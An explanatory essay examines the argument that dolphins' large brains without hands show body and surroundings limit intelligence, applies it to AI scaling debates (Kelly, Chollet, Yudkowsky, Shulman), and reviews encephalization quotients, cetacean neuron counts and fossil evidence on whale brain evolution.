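# Is intelligence one scalable quantity? Dolphin brains, bodies and the limits of artificial intelligence

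## The argument from dolphins and the claims inside it

The argument from dolphins holds that body and surroundings limit what a mind can become or do. Some people now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). Dolphins have large brains for their bodies, and their ancestors had such brains millions of years before human ancestors did, yet dolphins have built no technology. If a large brain led on its own to a larger one, and then to mastery over the surroundings, dolphins should have developed both by now. Proponents conclude that machines are limited by body and surroundings too.

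Dolphins are toothed whales (odontocetes), a group that also includes porpoises and sperm whales. They descend from land mammals whose forelimbs became flippers, so a dolphin can steer with its flippers but cannot grip anything with them. When biologists call a dolphin's brain large, they usually mean large relative to the size expected for its body. This relative size, called encephalization, is commonly measured by the encephalization quotient (EQ), which is the actual brain mass divided by the mass predicted from body mass.

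The argument also depends on natural selection, in which inherited traits that lead to more surviving offspring become more common in the next generation. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so a bigger brain spreads only if its benefits at the time lead to more surviving offspring despite the extra energy it uses. Benefits that would arrive a million years later don't help it spread.

Set out in order, the argument runs:

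1. Dolphins had large brains millions of years before humans did.
2. Their brains then stopped growing.
3. They stopped because an animal without manipulative limbs gains little from more brain.
4. So body and surroundings bound intelligence.
5. So more computation need not give ever more capable AI.

Fossils can settle whether dolphin brains grew early and then reached a plateau, a long period with no upward trend in relative size. It is harder to test why they stopped growing, because there is no lineage of dolphins with hands for comparison. The argument then generalizes from one branch of mammals to intelligence as a whole. In doing so, it shifts slightly from the claim that a larger brain brought no net benefit to the claim that intelligence can go no further. The last step applies a finding about animals under natural selection to machines that companies design and pay for. Its conclusion,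 that more computation *need not* give ever more capable AI, is modest, because it could be true even if more computation kept improving AI for decades.

No text found so far contains all five steps, though there may well be one in the older literature on whales or on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Individual steps appear in separate places. An early source is *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us*, which Stuart Armstrong posted on the forum LessWrong no later than September 2014. Armstrong wanted to know which stage in the history of life is improbable enough to explain why we see no signs of other civilizations. Dolphins interested him because their last common ancestor with humans was a small mammal that lived in the time of the dinosaurs, so dolphin intelligence arose independently of ours and is presumably not hard to evolve. He admitted that this reasoning puts intelligence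 on something like a linear scale. A commenter added the step about hands, arguing that dolphins are social enough to be selected for cleverness, but that complex tools are infeasible without a body part capable of fine manipulation. Neither drew a conclusion about the limits of AI.

Later versions of the argument differ in emphasis. An episode of the podcast AGI with Carlos, which began in 2024, includes a thought experiment about how long human brains in dolphin bodies would take to build printing presses. Wack (2026), in *Beyond scaling*, connects whale brains with limits on AI through wiring and energy. He sorts vertebrate intelligence into four levels (rodent, primate, human and cetacean, meaning whales and dolphins), each with its own brain architecture and energy strategy, and sees parallels with the energy used for communication that now constrains AI.

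### Four claims that need separating

Much of the argument's pull comes from running together four claims:

- Intelligence is one number, or scalar, so that one can rank any two minds as more, less or equally intelligent.
- More brain, or more computation, raises intelligence.
- What intelligence is worth to its owner depends on the owner's body and surroundings.
- Intelligence has a ceiling, a level that nothing can pass whatever anyone spends.

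None of these implies any of the others, and for each of them a case exists in which it holds alone.

In an imaginary league of game-playing programs, a single rating predicts the winner of every match in every game. Programmers can always raise a program's rating with better code, but a faster chip adds nothing, and a rating point earns the same prize money wherever the program runs. Intelligence in this league is one number, but more computation does not raise it, its value does not depend on surroundings, and it has no ceiling.

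Suppose instead that one program translates and another proves theorems. Each improves every time its computation doubles, without limit, and customers pay the same for the output wherever they receive it. More computation makes each program more capable, but there is no standard for how many theorems equal a translation, so neither program ranks above the other.

How useful an ability is depends on the animal's surroundings. A squirrel's memory of where it buried its nuts is very useful in a wood with hard winters, but much less so where food lies about all year. This would be true even if practice improved the memory without limit, extra brain tissue did nothing for it, and nobody could rank the squirrel against a parrot.

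A ceiling can also exist on its own. One program plays perfect noughts and crosses, and another plays perfect Connect Four. More computation can't improve either program, and neither ranks above the other across the two games. A win also counts the same wherever the game is played.

Real cases are messier, but the distinctions hold up in them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, calls OpenAI's GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that can solve Millennium Prize problems in mathematics and cannot be his video editor. He adds that it does basically everything far better than GPT-3 did. A system can thus improve nearly across the board and still have a profile too uneven for one number to describe. (How much of that improvement came from computation is another matter: in a comparison Patel commissioned, better data explained more of the progress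 in the first stage of training than better model designs did.)

One can also believe that surroundings matter without believing in a ceiling on intelligence. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, cites Amodei's remark that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust" as a reminder that even superintelligent AI would meet bottlenecks in the physical world. A slow laboratory limits what an intelligent system gets done this year, but that doesn't mean the system couldn't be more intelligent.

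Some arguments against runaway AI don't depend on bodies or on the dolphin case. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress. He doubts that progress will run away because, on his reading of the data, the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

### Who has argued what

*The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017), makes the clearest case against a single scale of intelligence. In his central example, Kelly asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a dolphin, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla. He says no scientific evidence supports any such ranking, because animals have many kinds of cognition, each with its own measure. Squirrels remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no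 human could do. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase.

Kelly's conclusion goes further than his example supports. If one mind is better than another at every kind of cognition, it is more intelligent however those kinds are weighted, so the two can be ranked without a single scale. Kelly answers that engineering always involves trade-offs, so no one machine will do everything better than people do. But this is a prediction about machines, and his list of animals does not establish it.

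Kelly also argues for a ceiling. Temperature, space and speed are all finite as far as scientists know, so reason is presumably finite too, and he asks why humans might not already be at the maximum. But even if reason is finite, that doesn't show where the limit lies. His case against "thinkism", his term for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back, is stronger. He argues that experiments on cells have to wait for the cells to respond, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. This argument concerns what intelligence can achieve in given surroundings, so it would hold even if intelligence had no upper limit. Kelly grants that he could be wrong. CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from Princeton's technology policy centre, describes his case as unconvincing.

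François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, made the fullest case that intelligence depends on its situation. His 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" argues against the idea that an AI slightly better than humans at solving problems would design a better AI, which would design a better one still, until AI far surpassed human intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-standing proponent of that idea, quotes much of the essay and answers it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

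Chollet suggests that a newly created human brain, placed in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea, might not survive more than a few days, because it comes with built-in expectations of grasping hands and of eyes on a moving head. He also says that children who grow up outside human culture do not develop human intelligence. He concludes that tuning the brain alone cannot raise intelligence without limit, just as speeding up the conveyor belt does not raise a factory's output. In his view, mind, senses, limbs and surroundings have to develop together, and the surroundings are currently the bottleneck.

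Yudkowsky replies that the octopus case shows less than it seems to. Perhaps the part of the brain that controls movement is too specialised to learn eight arms. But people have learned to drive cars and fly aeroplanes by deliberate effort, and a system trained on randomly generated bodies might pick up a new one quickly. A system could need some experience of a body without needing so much that progress slows. He also asks why humans became much more capable than chimpanzees if both depend on their bodies and surroundings. This last point seriously weakens any argument that infers a limit on capability from that dependence alone. It doesn't refute the factory comparison, because one part of a system can still hold back the rest for a long time.

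The two also disagree about whether general intelligence exists. Chollet cites the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky's answer is that the actual world has regularities, and some methods exploit more of them than others. He illustrates this with predictors of coin flips. One always gives heads a probability of 0.73, which is ideal for exactly one kind of biased coin. Laplace's rule of succession starts with no idea of the bias and, after *M* heads and *N* tails, gives the next flip a probability of heads of

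(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

After a few hundred flips, Laplace's rule does nearly as well as the fixed guess on that coin, and it also learns any other bias. A person is more general still, and would notice a repeating pattern of one head and two tails, where Laplace's rule would only settle on a one-third chance of heads. So "more general" can mean something even if no method wins in every conceivable world. This gives a rough order between methods that differ widely in generality, but not a score for each animal.

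Chollet has since partly moved away from the position that intelligence exists only relative to a situation. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) calls for a definition that allows systems to be compared with each other and with humans. In a later post, which Alex Towell quotes and disputes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet describes intelligence as a conversion ratio, meaning how efficiently a system turns experience into models that work in new situations. Such a ratio has an optimum, so raising intelligence is like making a ball rounder, and further work eventually makes little visible difference. Chollet now places the limit in the mathematics of learning, whereas in 2017 he placed it in the surroundings. But a limit on efficiency is weaker than a limit on ability, because a perfectly efficient learner could still gain from more experience or a larger memory.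 Chollet answers that people already get most such advantages from external tools. Towell objects that a notebook can store 500 variables but does not let anyone think about all of them at once. He also uses the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that if the human mind is near an optimum, it is an optimum for the problems that human ancestors faced.

Chollet has been sceptical that more computation helps, and The Decoder reports his view that making models bigger no longer advances true intelligence. His ARC-AGI-3 test, released in 2026, uses game-like puzzles that a system must work out as it plays. The best models scored below 1% when it appeared. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports his comment that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). Higher scores alone, though, would not show how much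 of the gain came from computation.

Carl Shulman, who expects AI to keep improving, makes the point about hands most plainly. In a 2023 interview, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Patel asked Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, why other social animals had not reached human-level intelligence. Shulman explained that most lineages stop evolving larger brains when the drawbacks catch up with the benefits. He mentioned in passing that whales have quite large brains, partly because they are large themselves, but have no hands, which removes many of the ways a brain can be useful.

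The explanation favours scaling because those trade-offs are different for AI. In Shulman's example, a small animal has an even chance of dying every few months. If the period is three months, about one animal in a thousand lives long enough to use what it learned over a 30-month childhood. The cost of adding processors to a training run, by contrast, rises almost in proportion to their number. AI systems also enter a technological culture that already has jobs, such as software engineering, that reward mental work directly. Shulman uses the whale's lack of hands only to answer an objection. The evidence Shulman gives that more computation raises ability is mainly the human brain's resemblance to a scaled-up primate brain and the steady gains of AI models.

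A toy model shows how the plateau in dolphin brain size can fit both explanations. Suppose an animal with *c* units of brain has ability log *c*, which grows ever more slowly but has no upper limit. Suppose also that each unit of ability adds *w* offspring and each unit of brain reduces offspring by *k*. Natural selection then favours the brain size that maximises *w* log *c* − *kc*, which is *c* = *w*/*k*. At that size, the benefit of one more unit of brain just equals the loss. Halving *w*, as the loss of hands might, halves the favoured brain size, even though ability has no ceiling in the model. An AI developer faces different values of *w* and *k*, and so a different stopping point. Brain growth would also stop in a lineage whose ability had reached a ceiling, so we cannot tell the two explanations apart from the dolphins' plateau alone.

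## How brains are compared across species

Both the plateau and the claim that dolphins have large brains depend on how one measures brain size. The largest whales have the heaviest brains. A sperm whale's brain weighs about 8 kg, a killer whale's about 6 kg, an African elephant's about 4.4 kg, a bottlenose dolphin's about 1.6 kg and a human's about 1.35 kg. But larger animals have larger organs of every kind, and few people would conclude that an elephant is three times as intelligent as a person.

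Dividing brain mass by body mass goes wrong in the other direction. The brain makes up about one-fortieth of the body in humans, but also in mice, and about one-tenth in treeshrews. Small mammals do well on this ratio because brain mass rises more slowly than body mass from small species to large ones. Biologists describe the trend with an equation of the form

brain mass = *k* × (body mass)^*a*,

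where *a* is less than 1. On a graph with logarithmic scales, this is a straight line with slope *a*. If *a* is 2/3, a species with eight times the body mass of another has only four times the brain mass. A species' EQ shows how far it lies above or below the line.

### Working out the EQ

Harry Jerison, who developed the EQ in the late 1960s, fitted the line to a sample of mammals. His formula, with both masses in grams, is

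expected brain mass = 0.12 × (body mass)^(2/3).

For a 200 kg bottlenose dolphin, 200,000^(2/3) is about 3,420, so the expected brain mass is about 410 g. The actual brain weighs about 1,600 g, which gives an EQ of 1,600 / 410, or 3.9. For a 65 kg human, the expected mass is about 194 g and the actual mass about 1,350 g, which gives an EQ of 7.0.

Researchers disagree about whether the exponent should be 2/3. *Brain Mass and Encephalization Quotients in the Domestic Industrial Pig (Sus scrofa)* uses 2/3 but notes that recent studies favour 0.75 for heavy mammals. *The Brain of the Domestic Bos taurus*, on cattle, also uses 2/3 while acknowledging the alternatives. If the coefficient stays the same, a higher exponent predicts a bigger brain for a big animal and so lowers the dolphin's EQ. But changing the exponent also requires refitting the coefficient, and the result depends on which animals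 are included in the fit.

In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) fitted a separate line for each main part of the brain, using mammals other than primates. For the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet that makes up most of a large mammal's brain, the expected mass is 0.018 × (body mass)^0.756. Adding their predictions for the cortex, the cerebellum and the rest of the brain gives an expected brain mass of about 267 g for the dolphin, well below Jerison's 410 g. One likely reason is that they left out primates, which have large brains for their bodies.

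| Line | Expected dolphin brain | Dolphin EQ | Expected human brain | Human EQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jerison, exponent 2/3 | 410 g | 3.9 | 194 g | 7.0 |
| Exponent 3/4, equal to Jerison's line at a body mass of 1 kg | 638 g | 2.5 | 275 g | 4.9 |
| Sum of the lines from Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues | 267 g | 6.0 | 118 g | 11.4 |

The human EQ is between 1.8 and 2 times the dolphin's in every row, but neither EQ means much without the line used to calculate it. Published values for the bottlenose dolphin run from about 4 to above 5, and one widely copied figure is 5.26. The choice of line can easily produce this spread, and so can the choice of animal. Jerison's formula gives 5.26 for a 1,600 g brain if the dolphin weighs 128 kg instead of 200 kg.

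### Where EQ fails

EQ rests on the idea that a body of a given size needs a certain amount of brain to run it. According to *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans*, researchers have treated any brain beyond that amount as extra capacity for processing information. The paper also notes that an animal's EQ changes as its body mass changes over its life. Pigs are an extreme case. A newborn domestic pig has an EQ of 2.42 and an adult 0.38, but nobody takes this drop to mean that adult pigs are far less intelligent than newborns.

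Blubber causes a similar problem in dolphins, because it adds to body mass but presumably needs very little brain to control it. If a quarter of the 200 kg dolphin is blubber, leaving it out raises the dolphin's EQ from 3.9 to 4.7. It isn't obvious that one should leave it out, though, since the mammals in the reference group also carry fat.

Jerison's formula is least reliable for very large animals. It predicts a brain of 4.3 kg for a minke whale of average size, which weighs about 6.8 tonnes. The whale that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues examined had a brain of 2.7 kg, so its EQ would be about 0.6, lower than a sheep's. The whale may really have little brain beyond what its body needs. But few mammals weigh several tonnes, and at that size a small error in the exponent makes a large difference to the prediction. Killer whales, the largest dolphins, have published EQs of about 2.6 to 3.3,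 lower than the bottlenose dolphin's, although their brains are nearly four times as heavy.

EQ is also a poor guide to what animals can do. A gorilla's EQ (1.39) is lower than a red fox's (1.92) or a rhesus monkey's (2.1), and absolute brain size predicts performance on cognitive tests better than EQ does. Researchers can count brain cells in living species, but they have to rely largely on relative size for extinct whales, because a fossil skull preserves the brain's volume and not its cells.

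### Counting neurons

Two brains of the same mass can contain very different numbers of neurons. In primates, a cortex with ten times as many neurons is about 12 times as heavy, according to the scaling lines that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues report. In other mammals it is about 38 times as heavy, because neurons become more thinly spread as the cortex grows. A large primate brain therefore contains far more neurons than a cow's brain of the same mass would, or a whale's if whales follow the rule for other mammals. Researchers have long disputed whether whales do, and the two sides count neurons in different ways.

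The older method, stereology, estimates the total number of neurons from small samples of sliced tissue. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, used it on ten long-finned pilot whales, which belong to the dolphin family. They cut one hemisphere of each brain into slabs 1 cm thick and laid a grid of points over the slabs to estimate the volume of the neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the cortex in large mammals. To estimate density, they counted neurons under a microscope inside small imaginary boxes of known volume. Multiplying the density, 30.9 million neurons per cubic centimetre, by the volume, 1,209 cubic centimetres, gives about 37 billion neurons, with a range of 29 to 46 billion across the ten whales. This total is nearly twice the human number by the same method.

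In the newer method, the isotropic fractionator, researchers grind a block of brain in detergent until only the cells' nuclei remain whole, floating in liquid. Each cell has one nucleus, so counting the nuclei in a few drops and scaling up gives the number of cells. An antibody that sticks to the nuclei of neurons then shows what share of the cells are neurons. The researchers stir the liquid until it is uniform, so differences in cell density across the brain don't affect the count. The method destroys the tissue, so nobody can check afterward which layer a neuron came from.

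Counted this way, the human cortex has about 16 billion neurons and the African elephant's has only 5.6 billion. But the elephant has about 45 neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, which brings its whole brain to about 257 billion. In most mammals, including humans, the ratio is about four to one, so a human brain has roughly 80 billion neurons in all. Researchers who use neuron counts to compare intelligence usually look at the cortex, because elephants would rank far above humans by total count. They attribute the elephant's extra neurons to movement and sensation, perhaps in the trunk, though the cerebellum also contributes to thought.

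Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues dissolved the right half of one minke whale's brain, with the cortex in 148 separate blocks, and doubled the neuron count to cover both halves. They found 3.2 billion neurons in the cortex and 54 billion in the cerebellum. An earlier stereological study had put the minke's cortex at 12.8 billion neurons.

For killer whales the gap is wider. Ridgway, Brownson and colleagues (2019), in *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums may limit*, concluded that the killer whale has more cortical neurons than any other mammal. They counted neurons at four sites in the cortex and multiplied the average density by the cortex's area and thickness. Their figures for density and grey matter multiply to about 43 billion neurons for a killer whale and about 10 billion for a bottlenose dolphin. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues instead predict whale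 counts from brain mass, with an equation for whales and their hoofed relatives:

cortical neurons = e^17.052 × (brain mass in grams)^0.600.

This gives 4.7 billion for a killer whale and about 2 billion for a bottlenose dolphin.

| Animal | Brain mass | Cortical neurons, dissolved tissue | Cortical neurons, sliced tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | about 1.4 kg | 16.3 billion | about 20 billion |
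| African elephant | 4.4 kg | 5.6 billion | no figure |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 3.2 billion | 12.8 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 3.6 kg | 3.5 billion (predicted) | 37.2 billion |
| Killer whale | 6.1 kg | 4.7 billion (predicted) | about 43 billion |
| Bottlenose dolphin | 1.6 kg | 2.1 billion (predicted) | about 10 billion |

### Why the whale counts disagree

Stereology and the isotropic fractionator do not seem to conflict. Ridgway and colleagues cite comparisons in which the two methods gave similar answers on the same tissue, provided that the researchers took enough samples. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues argue that the researchers in the whale studies took too few. They point out that those in the earlier minke study examined 12 or 13 sections out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain. By their estimate, the average counting box contained less than one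 neuron.

The pilot whale study also relied on small samples. Mortensen and colleagues counted an average of 198 neurons per animal, so each neuron counted represented nearly 190 million. But a random sample of 198 has a chance error of only about 7 per cent, and small samples should produce underestimates as well as overestimates. The estimates for all ten pilot whales were 29 billion or more. If the true figure is around 3.5 billion, the error must come from some consistent bias, not from small samples alone.

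Uneven density could explain some of the gap between the counts. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues found nearly four times as many neurons per milligram in the minke's densest block of grey matter as in its sparsest, so a study that sampled mostly dense areas would overestimate the total. But even if the whole cortex were as dense as the densest block, it would contain only about 5 billion neurons, far fewer than 12.8 billion. To reach 12.8 billion, the sampling boxes would also have had to fall mainly in the densest layers within each area.

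Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues find a clearer mistake in how others averaged the layers. The killer whale density of 16,270 neurons per cubic millimetre is an unweighted average of six layers. The outermost layer, which is almost empty of neurons, should count for more because it is thick. But the correction isn't large enough to settle the dispute. Even if the outermost layer took up half the depth of the cortex and the others shared the rest equally, the killer whale would still have about 26 billion cortical neurons.

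The low count could also be too low if the antibody failed to mark some of the whale's neurons, because the researchers would have counted those as other cells. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues defend their method on the grounds that their number of non-neuronal cells agrees with the earlier study's. But they found 133 billion such cells in the cortex, so including 9.6 billion unmarked neurons would barely change the total. A better defence is that the antibody did mark 54 billion neurons in the same whale's cerebellum. The count of 3.2 billion is also close to the 3.4 billion that the rule for other non-primate mammals predicts for a cortex of that mass.

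The low count therefore looks more credible for the minke whale, though it comes from one animal. Extending it to dolphins is riskier because minkes are baleen whales, whose line separated from that of toothed whales, including dolphins, about 30 million years ago. Ridgway and colleagues also found that neuron density depends on the family as well as on brain size. Their killer whale had more neurons per cubic millimetre than a Cuvier's beaked whale, another toothed whale, even though the killer whale's brain was about three times as heavy. An equation based on brain mass alone would miss this difference. Dissolving the cortex of even one dolphin and counting its neurons would be a much better test.

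Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who helped develop the isotropic fractionator and co-wrote the minke study, has argued that the number of cortical neurons is the best anatomical guide to an animal's cognitive ability. If she is right, and pilot whales have twice as many of these neurons as humans, they should be cleverer than humans. Mortensen and colleagues stand by their count and conclude that neuron numbers are of little use for comparing distantly related groups of mammals. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues accept the theory and reject that count. Nobody has measured the cognitive abilities of pilot whales, so we can't use their behaviour to tell which group is right.

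### What the cetacean cortex is like

Both sides agree that neurons are sparser in a whale's cortex than in a human's, but disagree about how much. *Co‐evolution of cerebral and cerebellar expansion in cetaceans* (Muller and Montgomery, 2019) describes the cetacean cortex as thin and extremely folded, with few neurons for its volume but many synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other. The folding gives the cortex a very large surface.

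The cortex of whales and dolphins is also layered differently from ours. In humans and other primates, signals from the senses arrive mainly in the fourth of six layers. In whales and dolphins that layer is missing or barely developed, so the signals must take a different route. The outermost layer is thick but contains few neurons, while the layer beneath it is densely packed. In the killer whale, Ridgway and colleagues counted about 500 neurons per cubic millimetre in the outermost layer and 37,000 in the next. The areas for hearing and vision lie side by side near the top of the brain, and the frontal region, which is heavily involved in planning in humans, is small or absent.

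It is hard to say how much one whale neuron contributes to processing information. A study cited by Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues found that cortical neurons in minke whales have shorter and less branched dendrites, the fibres that receive signals, than those in giraffes, which belong to the same larger group of mammals. This suggests that each whale neuron takes in less information, although Ridgway and colleagues warn that the researchers had preserved the brains differently, which could exaggerate the contrast. The high density of synapses suggests instead that each neuron takes in more, because many synapses are shared among few neurons. All the cortical neurons in minke whales also contain a protein involved in producing heat, compared with about 35 per cent in related land mammals, so some of the tissue's energy may go into keeping the brain warm in cold water.

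The comparison also depends on which part of the brain is measured. Muller and Montgomery found that both the cerebrum, which includes the cortex, and the cerebellum are greatly enlarged relative to the rest of the brain in cetaceans, as they are in primates. A bottlenose dolphin's cerebellum is about 50 per cent larger than a human's, and Ridgway and colleagues estimate that it contains about 20 per cent more neurons.

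### Whether dolphins have "human-level" brains

The bottlenose dolphin's brain is "human-level" in mass, but its EQ is only slightly more than half the human value. Its cortex has between an eighth and two-thirds as many neurons as a human's, depending on the counting method. Killer whales and pilot whales are the only dolphins in these comparisons whose cortex may have as many neurons as ours, and the two methods' counts for them differ about tenfold.

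Conclusions about killer whale intelligence can depend on which neuron count is used. *Considerations on orca intelligence*, a forum post, starts from 43 billion cortical neurons in killer whales and 21 billion in humans, and gives a 20 per cent chance that the average killer whale's potential for abstract reasoning is at least six standard deviations above the human average. The author warns that neuron densities can differ between studies, but hopes that the counting method keeps the error small. If killer whales have only 4.7 billion, they have less than a third of the human number, and the estimate loses its main anatomical support. One commenter objected to the reasoning even if the higher count is right, because a doubling of brain size in humans is associated with a gain of perhaps 1.2 standard deviations in IQ.

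The counts also matter to the argument from dolphins, which treats dolphins as a test of what a large brain achieves without hands. If the low counts are right, a bottlenose dolphin has about 2 billion cortical neurons, between a rhesus monkey's 1.7 billion and a baboon's 2.9 billion. Monkeys have hands but have built no technology either, so a shortage of neurons could explain dolphins' lack of technology just as well as their lack of hands does. If the high counts are right, the killer whale would make a better test than the bottlenose dolphin, because it would have at least as many cortical neurons as a human but could grip a tool only with its mouth.

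## What the fossils show about dolphin brain size

Brains almost never fossilise, so the evidence on whether dolphin brains grew early and then stopped growing comes from skulls.

### Estimating brain and body from a skull

*From fossils to mind* explains that a growing brain leaves its imprint on the surrounding bone, so the cavity inside a fossil skull shows the brain's approximate size. Because hardened sediment often fills the cavity, researchers scan the skull with computed tomography (CT), which produces a stack of X-ray slices. They trace the cavity on each slice, multiply its area by the slice's thickness and add up the results to get the cavity's volume.

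The brain does not fill the whole cavity, because membranes, blood vessels and fluid take up some of the space. David Waugh and J. G. M. Thewissen (2021), in *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans*, measured how much. One bowhead whale, a baleen whale, had a brain of 2.9 kg in a cavity of 8.4 litres, so about 66 per cent of the cavity was not brain. In a beluga, which is a toothed whale, the figure was 21 per cent. Much of the remaining space holds fluid that drains away when someone opens the skull, so researchers who had weighed only the membranes and vessels underestimated it. From 26 living species of mammals, Waugh and Thewissen derived the formula

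log₁₀(brain mass in grams) = 0.933 × log₁₀(cavity volume in cubic centimetres) + 0.088.

This formula gives a brain mass of about 507 g for a cavity of 638 cubic centimetres, a fifth less than if the whole cavity were counted as brain.

Body mass is harder to estimate, because few fossil whales have complete skeletons. Researchers often use the occipital condyles, two knobs of bone where the skull meets the neck, which are wider in heavier whales. Waugh and Thewissen's formula is

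log₁₀(body mass in kilograms) = 3.135 × log₁₀(condyle width in millimetres) − 3.575.

A width of 126 mm gives a body mass of about 1,020 kg. Mass rises with roughly the cube of the width, so a 5 per cent error in the width changes the mass by about 17 per cent. The choice of bone can change the estimate far more. Waugh and Thewissen cite a study of a few fossils in which mass estimates from the width across the cheekbones were 136 per cent larger than those from the condyles. Using the larger mass lowers an animal's EQ by more than 40 per cent.

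### Two rises in 47 million years

Most later work on whale brain evolution builds on data from *Origin and Evolution of Large Brains in Toothed Whales* (2004). Marino, McShea and Uhen scanned 66 fossil skulls, obtained brain and body sizes for 36 fossil species, and compared them with those of 144 modern animals. The oldest fossils, from 47 million years ago, belong to the archaeocetes, the early whales from which both toothed and baleen whales descend.

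Archaeocetes had small brains for their bodies, with an average EQ of about 0.46. Toothed whales from the Oligocene, which began about 34 million years ago, averaged about 2.1, and the two groups' ranges did not overlap. EQ rose again with the delphinoids, the branch that contains dolphins, porpoises, belugas and narwhals. By 15 million years ago, in the middle Miocene, delphinoids had appeared with an average of about 3.5. They alone had the highest values then, as they do today.

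The averages barely changed after that. The delphinoid average is now about 3.3, which is not a statistically significant change, and the average for all toothed whales has stayed at about 2.5. Marino and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other exponents in the EQ formula and found the same pattern.

Marino and colleagues also tested whether increases in EQ outnumbered decreases along the branches of the family tree, as one would expect if natural selection had consistently favoured larger brains relative to body size. Increases were slightly more common, but not significantly so, and they were no larger than the decreases. Individual lineages may still have been under selection for larger brains, but the researchers found no evidence of such selection across the family tree as a whole.

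### Smaller bodies or bigger brains

EQ can rise because the brain grows or because the body shrinks. Between the archaeocetes and the Oligocene toothed whales, average brain mass in Marino and colleagues' sample rose by 4 per cent, from 749 g to 782 g, while average body mass fell from 1,654 kg to 207 kg. An eightfold fall in body mass multiplies EQ by about four even if the brain stays the same size, so smaller bodies account for nearly all of the rise in EQ. *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition* also describes a substantial decrease in body size and a more moderate increase in brain size.

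Montgomery, Geisler and colleagues (2013), in *The evolutionary history of cetacean brain and body size*, found that body size also mattered later. Brain mass and body mass both tended to increase over the history of whales, but EQ fell in many lineages because the body outgrew the brain. They attribute the difference in EQ between baleen and toothed whales to a rapid increase in body size in baleen whales and a period of decrease in toothed whales.

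An extinct dwarf elephant from Sicily is an extreme case of the same effect. *Brain evolution in Proboscidea (Mammalia, Afrotheria) across the Cenozoic* (Benoit, Legendre and colleagues, 2019) gives it a body mass of 168 kg and an EQ of 4.8. Its full-sized relative weighed several tonnes and had a brain three to five times as heavy as the dwarf's, but an EQ of 1.1 to 1.5. The dwarf's EQ was higher because its body had shrunk much more than its brain.

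A rise in EQ can be meaningful even when it comes from a smaller body. If whales had followed the usual relation between brain and body size, an eightfold drop in body mass would have cut their brains to about a quarter of their former size. Something kept their brains large while their bodies shrank, but that is different from their brains continuing to grow.

Waugh and Thewissen doubt that the change in body size was so large. Earlier researchers had mostly estimated the mass of Eocene whales (those older than about 34 million years) from vertebrae or body length, and the mass of later whales from the condyles, so the method changed at the same point in the fossil record where EQ seemed to jump. For *Zygorhiza*, a late archaeocete, Marino and colleagues used a body mass of 2,040 kg, whereas Waugh and Thewissen estimate 707 kg from the condyles of one specimen. The lower mass alone doubles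 the animal's EQ. Their mass estimates for later whales are generally higher than previous ones, which lowers those whales' EQs and narrows the gap further.

Waugh and Thewissen use the condyle method on both sides of the boundary and date the rise in EQ to the origin of the basilosaurids, a family of late archaeocetes, about 5 million years before the Oligocene began. Basilosaurids had significantly higher EQs than earlier archaeocetes, but Oligocene toothed whales did not have significantly higher EQs than basilosaurids. The samples are tiny, with three species of earlier archaeocetes, three of basilosaurids and four of toothed whales, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that nothing changed when toothed whales appeared. When Waugh and Thewissen discuss body mass, they call the apparent jump an artefact of the changed method and not a real shift in EQ, but in their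 conclusions they call it an artefact "at least in part".

Waugh and Thewissen's statistical tests end in the Oligocene, so they don't cover the rise at the origin of delphinoids. In living delphinoids, the relation between condyle width and body mass differs from that in other whales, so Waugh and Thewissen kept the older formula for fossil delphinoids and used their own for the rest. This is reasonable, but the formula now changes at the origin of delphinoids, much as the method once changed at the start of the Oligocene. They also note that it is unclear whether all delphinoids follow the same relation.

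The date of the delphinoid rise may also be too late. Most of the dated Miocene delphinoid fossils in Marino and colleagues' table belong to the small early dolphin *Kentriodon*, including one that is 18 million years old and has an EQ of 2.7. *Dawn of the Delphinidans* (Nobile, Collareta and colleagues, 2024) describes a *Kentriodon* skull from Italy that is between 20.4 and 19.0 million years old. The back of the braincase is missing, so the skull provides no new measurement of brain volume, but it shows that the genus existed well before 15 million years ago. Nobile and colleagues place *Kentriodon* among the archaic members of a wider group that includes several river dolphins as well as delphinoids, so the rise may have begun before delphinoids became a separate branch.

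### No trend within toothed whales

Serio, Castiglione and colleagues (2019), in *Macroevolution of Toothed Whales Exceptional Relative Brain Size*, used a different method to look for a trend. They placed 89 whale species, 33 of them extinct, on a family tree and estimated how brain size, adjusted for body size, had changed along each branch. They then compared the trait's slope over time with slopes from 100 simulations in which the trait changed at random.

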